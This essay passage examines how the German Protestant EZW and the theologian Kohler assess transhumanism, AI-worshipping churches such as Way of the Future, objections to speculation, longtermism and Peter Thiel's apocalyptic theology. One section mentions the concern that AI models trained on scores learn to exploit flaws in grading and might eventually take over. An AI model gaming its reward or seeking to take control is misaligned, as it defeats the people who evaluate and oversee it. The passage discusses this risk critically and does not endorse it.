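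The EZW's popular reference book, *ABC der Weltanschauungen* (Utsch, 2021), has 28 keyword entries on subjects from superstition to yoga, but none on transhumanism or AI. Utsch explains in the foreword that the staff chose the entries subjectively and mainly followed public interest, so they presumably expected more interest in subjects such as homeopathy and Scientology. The EZW's online lexicon already had more than 170 entries by then and may cover transhumanism or AI. None of the twelve items on the EZW's news page, *Neues aus Religion, „Sekten“ und Weltanschauungen*, is about AI or Silicon Valley. The page's subjects include a dispute among German Buddhists and a bestselling novel about a "tradwife".

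The September 2019 issue, the 2021 reference book and the news page contain nothing on longtermism or on organised movements concerned with AI risk, but this sample is too small to establish the journal's position. German-speaking theologians in general were interested in AI and transhumanism. In 2023 van Oorschot found almost 300 entries on these topics in the IxTheo database and wrote that the debate had practically exploded.

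### Adopting transhumanism and worshipping it

In a footnote to the EZW article, Kohler distinguishes between religious people who adopt transhumanism and people who treat transhumanism itself as a religion. The first kind includes Mormon and Christian transhumanists, who fit transhumanism into the faith they already had. For the second kind, Kohler lists five groups that have organised themselves as churches, among them Terasem and the Turing Church, which both hope that future technology will overcome death. He gives only their websites and does not describe what they teach.

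Way of the Future, also on the list, is the most directly concerned with AI. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, set it up in the 2010s to promote the worship of a godhead based on artificial intelligence.

These churches seem hard to reconcile with Kohler's theory that the transhumanist idea always needs a host, because it is not obvious how such an idea could become a religion by itself. His answer, given in a parenthesis, is that this sort of transhumanism is a naturalistic interpretation. Naturalism, the view that nature is all there is, would then be the host, and the combination would function as a religion. His example, in another footnote, is from well before Silicon Valley. Julian Huxley regarded his own evolutionary humanism as a new and better religion that would plan humanity's future with science and technology and had no room for metaphysics.

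Way of the Future fits the theory less well. Kohler's three convictions are about developing human potential, whereas this church worships a machine. Someone could believe in such a machine without wanting to improve human beings. Loh's category of technological posthumanism, which aims to create an artificial superintelligence, describes the church better than Kohler's idea of transhumanism does.

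Kohler is also unclear about who decides that something is a religion. He first writes of a transhumanism that is "regarded as" a religion and then of one that understands itself as a religion. If the adherents decide, only a few small churches qualify, and Kurzweil does not, because he does not claim to have founded a religion. He may well qualify if observers decide, since he promises a life without death. Scholars often use "quasi-religion" for what observers classify this way, meaning a secular movement that serves some of the functions of a religion, such as promising salvation.

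### Ideology or pseudo-religion?

The same difficulty underlies the dispute between Heil and Woyke over whether transhumanism is an ideology or a pseudo-religious ideology. Kohler thinks each of them mistook one form of transhumanism for the whole. He traces the features they describe to the naturalistic worldview to which transhumanism has become attached. In the EZW article, he allows for a range of forms, from ideology to religion and from open and pluralist to closed and exclusive.

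This is a sensible way to end an argument about transhumanism in general, but it helps less in judging a particular group, because Kohler gives no test for telling a religion from an ideology. He opens the article by asking whether Christian talk of a God who is near to human beings, but not within them, still matters when human beings are deifying themselves. Later he objects to people who place their longing for redemption in speculative technology. He therefore seems to look for worship and hope of salvation. By that standard, Kurzweil's hope of immortality is religious, but a wish for ten more healthy years is not.

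An adviser helping a worried family may not need to decide whether a belief about AI counts as a religion. In an entry for the reference book that Utsch edited, Matthias Pöhlmann calls superstition a breach of the First Commandment, by which people flee into false security or avoid ethical responsibility. He also warns that rational argument often fails to help, and tells pastoral workers to ask about the person's motives and fears. He does not discuss AI, but advisers could take much the same approach with somebody who obeys a chatbot as an oracle or waits for a machine to take charge of the world.

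### The case against speculation

Kohler complains that discussion of transhumanism is full of utopias and dystopias, such as immortality and the extinction of humanity. Since nobody can verify such scenarios, he considers restraint and careful judgement a valid strategy for the church. He prefers shaping the present instead, and in support he cites Volker Jung, then head of the Protestant church in Hesse and Nassau, who published a book on staying human in a digital world in 2018.

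Kohler mentions the two standard transhumanist replies to the charge of utopianism. Max More says that transhumanists want continual improvement, not a final perfect state. Sorgner treats the grand visions as a rhetorical device to draw attention to the agenda. Kohler asks how convincing this can be when many transhumanists describe utopian futures with complete conviction. That is a fair question about those transhumanists, but by his own theory they cannot speak for the rest.

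His objection has several parts, which can be judged separately. He argues that every forecast is uncertain and that people absorbed in the future neglect those around them. At the end of the EZW article, he also complains that too many people pass off uploading as probable, or as "only a matter of time", and that too few bring the discussion back to the present.

### Does the objection reach warnings about AI?

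Kohler aimed these remarks chiefly at technologies like mind uploading, which nobody could do in 2019. Warnings about AI now concern a technology already in use. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is among the researchers who take the risk of an AI takeover seriously. A common worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so the models learn to exploit flaws in the grading.

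The objection about knowledge applies to only part of this. Researchers can test today whether a model games its grading, so that is not speculation in Kohler's sense. The claim that such behavior could lead to a takeover is a forecast, and Kohler can fairly call it uncertain. But the case for waiting to see depends on what keeps a given model from doing great harm. If only its limited abilities do, there is no reason to expect its successors to be equally harmless.

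The objection about attention is weaker. Kohler contrasts speculation with care for people in the present, but if a takeover came within a decade or so, most of its victims would be people alive now. He could answer that a church has limited time, and that time spent on a takeover is taken from people who need help today. That answer works only if a takeover is very unlikely, so it depends on the kind of estimate he distrusts.

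Nor does uncertainty favour doing nothing. Suppose there were a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, and a government that faced such odds from a dam or a virus would not wait for proof. Kohler himself grants that people can act without knowing the future. He also treats utopias and dystopias alike, although mistakes about them have different costs. People who wrongly dismiss a promise of immortality can change their minds when the technology arrives, while nobody can correct a wrongly dismissed warning of extinction. (A transhumanist would point out that the first mistake costs lives too, if it delays a cure for ageing.)

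Precaution has its own well-known weakness, because the same arithmetic gives enormous weight to any imaginable disaster, however far-fetched, if it would kill enough people. Kohler's demand for realism helps here because it requires people who warn of a catastrophe to say how it would happen and what evidence there is for each step. It also favours measures that make sense across a wide range of probabilities, such as testing models before release, over measures that help only if the worst forecast is true.

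His complaint about presentation still applies to anyone who announces the end of humanity as a settled fact. It applies more to Kurzweil, who predicted a date for mind uploading, than to people who describe a risk and say how it could happen.

### Longtermism and Thiel, from outside the EZW

Some people's concern about AI is connected with a particular view about future generations, though such concern doesn't require one. Longtermists hold that making the far future go well is among the most important moral tasks today. EA Forum's *Longtermism*, a reference page of the effective altruism movement, derives this view from three claims: future people matter morally; most people who will ever exist will live in the future, unless Earth-originating intelligence dies out early; and people alive today can predictably influence whether those people exist and how well their lives go. Strong longtermism,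 which the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill introduced, makes the long-term future *the* key priority instead of one among several.

Kohler does not discuss longtermism, but his argument about knowledge would be relevant to the third claim because it includes the word "predictably". His argument about attention would count mostly against the strong version, which ranks the needs of present people second. Neither argument applies to the claim that future people matter.

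Readers looking for German theological writing on the subject have to turn to *feinschwarz*, an online magazine that the EZW does not publish and whose articles are not evidence of the EZW's views. In an article with the ironic-sounding title *KI wird uns alle umbringen!* ("AI will kill us all!"), Julian Müller looks for the intellectual background of the alarm about AI in effective altruism and longtermism. He describes effective altruism as the effort to do as much good as possible. It is rooted in the early work of the philosopher Peter Singer, but took shape only after experimental economists found ways to measure what aid projects achieve. Effective altruists could then rank programmes by effect and cost and support only the best.

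On this account, the movement began with the practical help for present people that Kohler asks for. Longtermists cannot use the same method, because nobody can run a trial on the far future, so their estimates deserve less trust than a comparison of aid projects. But the origin of the alarm about AI does not determine whether it is justified, and the concern about how companies train their models can be judged without accepting or rejecting longtermism.

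The other *feinschwarz* article concerns Peter Thiel, the Silicon Valley billionaire who co-founded PayPal and helped J. D. Vance's rise to the White House. Florian Baab analyses what he calls Thiel's apocalyptic "crypto-theology" and warns that pseudo-theological ideologies can have nasty consequences. Baab thinks that if anything ought to be stopped, it is these ideologies. His term resembles Woyke's "pseudo-religious ideology", but Woyke was describing what he saw as a secular movement with religious features, whereas Thiel uses explicitly Christian ideas for what Baab regards as ideology.

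Thiel's main figure is the Antichrist, the great enemy of Christ in the last days. Fortune (2026) argues that the institutions Thiel presents as spiritually treacherous are in practice those of the regulatory state, including the EU's AI Act and the Paris climate agreement. Thiel had opposed such rules on political and economic grounds for decades before he added religious ones. According to Fortune, the religious argument extends a long effort to bring Silicon Valley libertarians and conservative Christians together.

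In his apocalyptic thinking, Thiel fears people who want to control technology, while those who fear an AI takeover fear the technology itself. A general objection to end-time speculation would apply to both fears without distinguishing them. Kohler's advice to examine the worldview behind a vision of the future is more useful here, because Thiel's case against regulation now rests partly on a reading of the Bible, which theologians are well placed to check.
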